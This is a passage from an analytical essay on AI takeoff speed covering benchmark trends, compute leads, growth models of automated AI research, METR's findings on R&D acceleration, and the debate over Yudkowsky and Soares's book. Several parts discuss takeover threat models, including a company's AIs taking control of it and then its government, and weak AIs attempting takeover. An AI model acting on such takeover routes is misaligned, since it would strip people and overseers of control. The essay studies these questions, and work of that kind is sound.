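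Anthropic provided a limited example in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected partners, who used it to find and fix software flaws before the public had access. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A developer can evidently do a great deal with a model that most people can't use. Complete secrecy would be much more expensive, because the company would lose its revenue while competitors kept theirs and could spend it on catching up. A government could cover that cost more easily than a private investor, which makes secrecy more plausible for a national project.

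### Companies and countries

Christiano has since made a similar distinction in a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He agrees that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that shorter leads would be enough if progress sped up, but he doubts that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could use AI to help it take control of the government through lobbying and activism. He usually imagines that the company's own AIs have already taken it over. He also guesses that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage.

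On this view, the United States' seven-month lead over China matters more than the seven weeks a typical model spends in first place. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, so China has not taken the lead in that time. The U.S. lead has continued since 2025. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier.

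A national lead is decisive only if the country can use it to dominate others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not take over the world. Commenters in Katja Grace's reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One thought that bombing Soviet cities in the first year would have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that its air defences were good by 1945. Grace thought the United States could plausibly have dominated the world, but that any small group within it would have found it hard to use the weapons that way.

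Short leads are good evidence against a single company slowly building an unbeatable advantage while competitors can buy its products and copy its methods. They are much weaker evidence against Bostrom's fast takeoff, because if AI could go from human level to strong superintelligence in two weeks, a company with a seven-week lead could get there before its competitors reached human level.

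## AI that speeds up AI research: where a smooth trend could bend

A lead of a few weeks matters much more if AI progress becomes ten times as fast, and the most likely cause of such a speedup is AI that does AI research. Some researchers expect this speedup but not a jump. They think ability will keep rising continuously relative to compute and research effort, as Shah and colleagues assume. But they also think AI will supply so much of that effort that progress becomes extremely fast in calendar time. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, which is a terrible place to ski even though it has no sudden drop from one millimetre to the next.

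Tom Davidson worked out this position in detail in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. *AI 2027* describes a faster version, in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within about a year. The philosopher William MacAskill expects a milder version, with perhaps three to five years of progress in a single year. At 14 ECI points a year, even that would mean a gain of 42 to 70 points, compared with 48 for the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2.

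### A growth model for automated research

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get from a fixed amount of compute. A standard model from the economics of innovation gives its rate of improvement as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × (research effort)^λ

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers get in one another's way. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

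Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of research effort gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and growth accelerates without limit. The outcome therefore depends on whether the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

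The table sets β at 0.5 and assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| Gain in software efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 32 times | 5.8 months | 5 months | 4.4 months |
| 1,024 times | 14 months | 10 months | 7.5 months |
| About 1 million times | 42 months | 20 months | 11 months |
| Unlimited | Never | Never | 15 months |

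Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the last entry only means that some physical limit would take over before then. The r = 0.8 column is also alarming because it shows a thousandfold gain in 14 months. Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency every one or two years, and at that pace the same gain would take one or two decades. After five doublings, the outer columns are only about six weeks apart, so it would be hard to tell early on which one the world was in.

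Growth is steady only if r is exactly 1, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that orderly growth needs finely balanced diminishing returns. But when r is close to 1, growth stays nearly steady for several doublings, so a self-improving AI need not immediately stall or explode.

The one-month starting point comes from a rough calculation by Davidson, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces. He supposed that by the time AI could do everything a researcher does, doubling software efficiency would take 4 million researcher-years, 100 times as many as when he wrote. A tenth of the computing power used to train such an AI could run 100 million copies of it. Dividing the researcher-years by the number of copies gives about two weeks, which Davidson stated as roughly a month.

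### Estimates of r and the shortage of compute

Epoch AI's researchers estimated r for computer chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 13% chance that the true value is above 1. Chess programs have long, clean records of playing strength, but the estimate is a doubtful guide to language models.

A more basic objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In the past, developers hired more people and bought more chips at the same time, so some of the progress attributed to people in an estimate of r may have come from the chips. Suppose research effort is the square root of labour times compute. If AI multiplies labour while compute stays fixed, effort grows only with the square root of labour, and r falls by half. An apparent r of 1.2 would really be 0.6. One reply is that better software reduces the compute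 each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That reply fails if good ideas can be identified only in experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

The shortage could also be more severe than a square root implies. Davidson used a formula from economics with a parameter, ρ, for how well one input can replace another. With labour and compute equally important at the start, it is

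research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches 0, this becomes the square-root rule. Davidson set ρ to −0.5, the value he found in the most similar parts of the economy. The next table holds compute fixed.

| Increase in labour | Research effort, ρ near 0 | Research effort, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 4.0 times |

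With ρ at −0.5, more thinking can make research at most four times as productive without more chips. Davidson's full model avoids this limit because spending and chip production also grow.

### Davidson's estimate of three years

Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of people's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of it. He expected AI far better than people at nearly everything 1 to 12 months after that.

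He first had to guess how much more "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better software) an AI would need to do 100% of cognitive work rather than 20%. Clever and dull people differ in brain size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. But he estimated that GPT-4 used about 100 times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and the step from 20% to 100% seems larger than the step between those two models. He settled on a range from 10 times to a billion times, with the most weight around 10,000. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while, so a 10,000-fold gap would take four years to close without help from AI.

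Davidson then ran many simulations, drawing 16 main parameters and about 50 minor ones from ranges he thought plausible. Most changes affected when human-level AI arrived but didn't remove the acceleration before it. The acceleration vanished if extra researchers hardly helped or bottlenecks dominated. According to Astral Codex Ten, the values needed for this don't match real economies, though 100 million AI workers would be an unusual workforce. Davidson's "conservative" settings also removed the acceleration, even with those two parameters back at their usual values.

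Some of his inputs are already out of date. He guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential in about 2034 and that human-level AI would arrive in about 2043. Those errors affect the date of takeoff more than its length, but they show how uncertain the inputs were in early 2023.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best measurement so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models, training compute and hiring. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. That period already includes most of the faster progress that began in 2024, so this is a second acceleration.

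The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

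METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. That counts against Todd's suspicion that an unusually large training run was one reason for Claude Mythos Preview's rapid gain on AECI in the spring, which he based partly on the model costing about five times as much to use. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

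Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's internal models rule out a single step at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress afterwards, a reading that could be defended from the released models alone. He also notes that the finding puts Anthropic several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

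### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps.

AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute still grows at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

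Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. Under the square-root rule, doubling software progress with no extra compute takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies their labour by about ten, as if each of them worked ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve, but this is weak support for her guess, since an earlier METR study found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. In the spring, Todd reported that staff put the gain from Mythos at fourfold, while Greenblatt estimated 1.6-fold, enough to speed up progress by only about a fifth.

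Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation extends a single measured doubling, whose size is uncertain. For the acceleration to compound, AI's contribution to research must also grow faster than ideas become harder to find, which is again the question about r.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models,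 not on what it had observed.

### Evidence from other developers and tests

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the lab's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November, The News International reported on an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if AI's help has replaced other sources of progress, or if the pace changed after the report. Google remains a counterexample for now, because a remark in an interview is weaker evidence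 than a measured index.

In a test called TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Under the square-root rule, a 2.3-fold gain in compute efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive with no extra labour. If such gains carry over to large experiments, they weaken the argument that a shortage of chips will hold AI research back.

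Epoch AI's results are less favourable. In an October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work and fell short on the open-ended ones, including designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen also concludes from early evidence that it cannot yet do so. TasteVal isolates one skill and leaves the coding to another agent, while Epoch AI's staff judged finished work, so a model could excel on TasteVal and still fail Epoch AI's tasks.

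Released models give a rough check on the pace. The best ECI score in April was GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3. In October Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, so the frontier gained nearly 13 points in about seven months. That is roughly 22 points a year, about one and a half times the earlier rate of 14 and close to METR's figure for all developers. But there was no speedup if GPT-5.5 Pro's true score was near 170.3, the top of its 90% interval. Fable 5.2 was only about five months ahead of the earlier trend, so it is better evidence of a steeper slope than of a large jump.

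### What a faster pace would prove

Both camps predicted that AI would accelerate its own development, so a doubled pace is hardly evidence for one view over the other. It is mainly evidence against the view that AI would improve at a fixed rate until it matched human researchers.

The way the speedup has arrived slightly favours Christiano. He predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was excellent at it, and the pace of research at Anthropic seems to have risen while models still couldn't do all of that research themselves. If this pattern had an 80% chance under his view and a 50% chance under Yudkowsky's, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.6.

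A bend in the trend could also look like a jump to outsiders. If a developer made two years of progress in one year and released nothing until the end, the public would see a model a year ahead of the old trend. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They want developers to track it in a standard form, because outsiders would otherwise have to guess from indirect signs.

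If automated research led to superintelligence within a year or two, benchmarks and economic growth might support different sides of the dispute. AI ability might rise continuously relative to inputs, as Christiano expects, while the economy stayed close to normal until superintelligence arrived, as Yudkowsky expects. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year that Christiano's slow takeoff requires.

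## What a smooth record can show about jumps near human level

The benchmark record mostly covers AI that people could still beat at many kinds of work, while the takeoff dispute concerns what happens once they can't. To get from one to the other, someone who expects continuous progress needs an argument like this:

1. General AI ability has risen since 2023 without a large jump.
2. Existing tests would have shown a large jump if there had been one.
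3. Whatever kept progress smooth will still do so when AI reaches human level.
4. So a large jump near human level is unlikely.

The claim about the past is well supported. GPT-4 was roughly on trend, o1 was about a year ahead of it, and Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead. Larger jumps happened in narrower fields, such as AlphaProof's in formal mathematics, but few well-funded developers had been competing there. The claims about the tests and the future are much easier to doubt.

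### What each hypothesis loses

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a smooth record was 95% under continuity, 20% under frequent jumps, and 80% under the "smooth until a late threshold" view. The record would then favour continuity over frequent jumps by 4.75 to 1 (95 ÷ 20), but over a late threshold by only about 1.2 to 1 (95 ÷ 80).

The next table applies these figures to two people, one who began undecided and one who already leaned towards continuity. Percentages are rounded.

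| Hypothesis | Undecided, before | Undecided, after | Leaning, before | Leaning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 33% | 49% | 70% | 82% |
| Frequent jumps | 33% | 10% | 15% | 4% |
| Late threshold | 33% | 41% | 15% | 15% |

The smooth record is strong evidence against frequent jumps but little evidence against a late threshold. The undecided person becomes more confident in a late threshold, because most of the lost probability comes from frequent jumps. The other person's total probability for sudden gains falls from 30% to 18%, and frequent jumps account for almost all of that fall.

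Even a ratio of 4.75 overstates the evidence for continuity, because "smooth" leaves out some of what happened. Progress also sped up in 2024 and stayed faster, and reasoning training may have been a bigger single advance than Christiano expected. If this fuller description had a 40% chance under continuity and a 25% chance under frequent jumps, the ratio would be only 1.6.

### Where a threshold could lie

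The 80% chance of a smooth record under a late threshold depends on where its supporters think the threshold is. The best ECI score rose by 48 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. If the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere in the 240 points above GPT-4, there was a 20% chance that models would have crossed it by now and an 80% chance of a smooth record. If it was equally likely to be anywhere in just the first 96 points, the chance of a smooth record was only 50%, and continuity would now be ahead by 1.9 to 1.

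Years of smooth progress have made the bolder version less likely, but if it is true, the jump is now closer. When GPT-4 came out, a year's progress of 14 points covered 15% of the places where the threshold might be. The same progress now covers 29% of the places that remain. Someone who thought continuity and this version equally likely in 2023 would have put the chance of a jump in the following year at about 7%, and should put it at about 10% today.

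Whether progress stays smooth also depends on what made it smooth. Competition between developers will probably persist for as long as they sell their models. Averaging over many separate skills would no longer smooth progress if one missing ability were holding back most of the remaining work. Inputs may not keep growing gradually if AI does most of the research.

Models have already passed very good human scores on graduate science questions and olympiad problems, and most of those scores show no break in trend at human level. That is decent evidence against a threshold at human level itself, but little evidence against one that depends on some ability models still lack.

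### Prediction or afterthought

The 80% is justified for a theory only if its supporters would have given roughly that figure in advance. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept METR's smooth curve and answer "Probably" when asked whether AI will cross critical thresholds. Critics could reasonably suspect the two of moving the jump into the future after it failed to appear.

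The older writings mostly clear them of the charge that they invented the story afterwards. Yudkowsky was using the first nuclear reactor as a model of sudden gains in 2013, and by Cotra's account in 2021, he thought AI's equivalent of the first flight was still to come. In a hostile review, *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier complains that the technology has been transformed since 2008 and "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". That is a serious complaint about a failure to learn, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge of inventing the story later.

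Some of their other expectations were less accurate. Collier points out that Yudkowsky underestimated how long AI would spend between the village idiot and Einstein. He also expected more gains as large as the transformer's. He therefore held parts of both sudden-gains views before 2023, and later evidence has left only the late-threshold part nearly intact.

The threshold theory survived the smooth record partly because it was vague. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* doesn't say where the thresholds are, and it allows for a dozen possible missing pieces. It also says that thresholds in human history may not apply to AI, since models had some knowledge of language and science from the start. This is honest, but a theory that could put the jump almost anywhere gains very little support when no jump comes.

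A footnote to the same page adds that AI progress looks "rather jumpy" from other points of view, and cites AlphaGo and the rise of language models. Both descriptions could be right on different measures. But anyone who gives a smooth record an 80% chance gives a jumpy one only 20%, so they can't count the same years as strong support under both descriptions.

### Scales without a natural unit

The claim that tests would have shown a jump assumes that scores measure ability the way a ruler measures length, with equal steps on the scale matching equal steps in ability. Mathematics tests don't work this way. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better.

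The S-shaped curve that links scores to ability determines how the ECI spaces models. It makes the step from 20% to 50% on any test equal to the step from 50% to 80%. Other curves might fit the data about as well, and they would change the distances between models while hardly changing their order. Shifting or stretching the whole scale evenly doesn't change the size of a jump measured in years, but stretching some parts more than others can.

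For example, o1 scored 8.4 ECI points above the trend for models without reasoning training, which put it 1.3 years ahead of that trend. If the right measure of ability were hours of work, doubling with every 5 ECI points, o1 would be 3.2 times as able as the trend implied. At the previous year's gain in hours, that would be a jump of about 3.7 years. AI Impacts prefers exponential trends for data like these, which would bring the figure back to 1.3 years. That preference is sensible for fitting trends, but it doesn't determine which unit is the right measure of ability.

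Measuring progress in hours also gives strange results. METR's time-horizon estimates rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. That increase is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5 when measured in hours, but it amounts to about 1.3 doublings.

The choice of tests can also distort a scale. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which suit reasoning models. The newer benchmarks in the ECI also have slopes that average about one and a half times those of the older ones. Part of the acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from a shift in the index towards what the new models did best. WeirdML has a shallow slope and showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation, though developers' neglect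 of such tasks would also explain it.

METR's time horizon may not independently confirm that progress sped up. Its shortest tasks come from a different collection than most of the longer ones. A long task resembles many short ones in a row, so a small gain in reliability changes the result much more than it would on a short task. As models moved from the first collection to the second, their horizons could have started to grow faster even if their ability kept rising at the same pace.

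These objections weaken claims about the exact size of a jump or a change in slope. They aren't evidence that a large jump took place, since a distorted scale can exaggerate jumps as easily as hide them. Some facts, such as how soon competitors matched o1, don't depend on the choice of scale. Revenue has a natural unit, money, and at the end of 2025 it was only about four months ahead of its trend. But customers pay for usefulness, which can lag far behind ability.

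### Abilities that the index misses

One number can also hide very uneven progress. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI first put its ECI at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate scores of 170 for mathematics, a record, and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores three points higher. The six-point gap equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

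An ability that no test covers is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's candidates for the missing piece include continual learning and long-term memory. Most benchmarks can't detect either, because the model starts each problem with nothing retained from earlier ones.

In July 2026 Epoch AI released EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better with practice. The models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness, with up to 21 objectives to complete. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the opening part 10 or 30 times, kept notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours.

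The scores of three leading models stayed flat over 30 games, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and random play loses 3.5. The models also tried few of the 32 basic kinds of deck, although they had many practice games to spare. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives to their scores, though a more detailed one later helped more.

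The result didn't last long. Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, one of the test's creators, reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human tester had used the same card, and older models had played it without discovering how much it could do. Epoch AI then banned the card.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models had also begun to learn from practice by October. Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one version of the test when it had ten games instead of two, and other leading models completed two or three more. At the time of an outside audit in July, the gains had been zero or negative.

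A model two points ahead on the index had gone from mediocre to perfect scores on a test of something the index barely measures. This is the best example so far of a smooth average coexisting with a sudden gain elsewhere, but it is a small one, because the leap came from one trick in one game. The auditors, Generality Labs, thought the test's set-up made models look worse at learning than they were, and Epoch AI accepts that the test probably doesn't measure the most they can do. Some of the apparent change since July may therefore reflect changes to the test.

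The speed at which agents learn from their surroundings may have its own trend. Among leading models released since September 2025, it has doubled about every three months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games, in a version of the test that lets a model carry its own notes forward. So far, learning has improved without any jump in general ability comparable to the human leap. However, these models learn by writing notes, and a model that could permanently absorb what it learned might behave differently.

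A model that learns on the job would also undermine safety testing. As Epoch AI points out, such a model could acquire a dangerous ability after its developer had tested and released it. Even a smooth record of scores from before release could then give no warning of that ability.

### Does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* need a jump?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares's book set off an argument about how much it matters whether takeoff is continuous. Collier objected that the book's case relies on a fast takeoff, which the book hardly defends. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier replied that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will get more than one attempt because they can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and she disagreed.

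Max Harms defends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He thinks AI could improve slowly and catastrophe could still be the most likely outcome. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers could learn a great deal from earlier space missions, but they would have only one attempt at deflecting the asteroid, because failure would kill everyone. Similarly, catching a weak AI that tries to take over provides useful information, but no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms also notes that continuous progress needn't be slow.

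Zvi Mowshowitz also thought Collier had misread the book. He wrote in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book "very explicitly does not depend on the foom", a nickname for runaway self-improvement, and that the AI in its fictional scenario doesn't go through one.

Collier then withdrew the part of her claim about runaway self-improvement but still thought the book needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. She pointed to the book's scenario, in which engineers leave an AI called Sable to think overnight and "a new sort of mind begins to think". The scenario's defenders answered that Sable has the same kinds of thoughts as earlier models and is better at acting on them. One commenter compared the technical advances behind Sable to those that separated OpenAI's earlier models from o1. If that comparison is fair,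 the scenario requires a step worth about a year of progress, and the benchmark record already includes a step of that size.

Much of the disagreement is about whether catastrophe is a danger or a certainty. A smooth record can't show that lessons from weaker systems will be enough, and Harms is right that people could fail at the end of a gradual process. But the book says that everyone will die, and Collier observes that this requires current methods to be certain to fail. She expects a period with a wide range of AIs that surpass human experts but can't take over the world alone, and thinks much would depend on how people used that period. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also criticized the book's reliance on a sudden leap, made the same point. He asked how anyone can be so sure that today's safety work, if it is merely insufficient rather than irrelevant, will still be insufficient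 after years of further work with help from AI.

Continuous progress therefore weakens the case for near-certain doom more than the case for serious danger. The size of this effect depends on whether safety methods keep working as models improve, which ability scores don't measure.

### Evidence that could come in time

Developers are in the best position to test continuity, because they can forecast a model's results while it is still training. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 but left out the 15 hardest programming problems. A more demanding test would include tasks that smaller models almost never solve and abilities that nobody has measured in earlier models. An independent group such as METR could keep the forecasts sealed until the results are in, then publish all of them, including the failures.

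Suppose a developer forecasts a model's results on ten new tests, with a 90% interval for each. Each result has a 10% chance of falling outside its interval if progress is continuous and, we assume, a 40% chance if jumps are frequent. If the tests are independent, one miss in ten favours continuity by almost 10 to 1, while four misses favour frequent jumps by about 22 to 1. Tests of the same model are never fully independent, so the real ratios would be smaller. Ten good forecasts could still be stronger evidence than the whole record was in the earlier calculation.

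Accurate forecasts would be weak evidence against a late threshold unless they covered the abilities that might produce it. Yudkowsky, Soares and others who expect such a threshold could make that view easier to test by naming an ability, saying what score would show that models have it, and predicting what should happen to other abilities within a year. If the ability is continual learning, for instance, they could say whether learning from notes counts. Without such a commitment, they can always respond to a smooth result by saying that models haven't reached the threshold yet.

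Epoch AI already plots each model's EBR-bench score against the score its ECI would predict, and it could publish those predictions before testing a new model. Tracking the gain from practice would be even more useful than tracking the score, since a steady rise from one model to the next would suggest a trend, and a sudden one would suggest a threshold. In September 2026, however, Epoch AI stopped publishing interactive charts of these gains and began analysing them internally.

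Researchers have also begun to test self-improvement directly. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from ten areas of AI research, in which an agent starts from a working solution and tries to improve it. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap between the starting score and the best possible one, the most of 13 models. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The best possible score can be a perfect one, so 29.7% doesn't show how far models are from human researchers. But the benchmark could still distinguish a rise of a few points with each new model from a leap to 80%, especially on pre-training.

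Whether models can complete real work is a useful check on all these tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Any employer could keep a similar set of private tasks and record in advance how many it expects the next model to complete. If models began to pass most of them at once while their ECI scores rose by only a few points, that would be evidence of a threshold in useful work, and employers would have that evidence before AI could do everything.

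All of this would miss a jump from the new kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects. Only its developers could warn of such a jump, by testing early versions on the same tasks and reporting how quickly the scores rose with each improvement. If Byrnes is right about how little time they would have, they would need to agree on those tests before they had impressive results.
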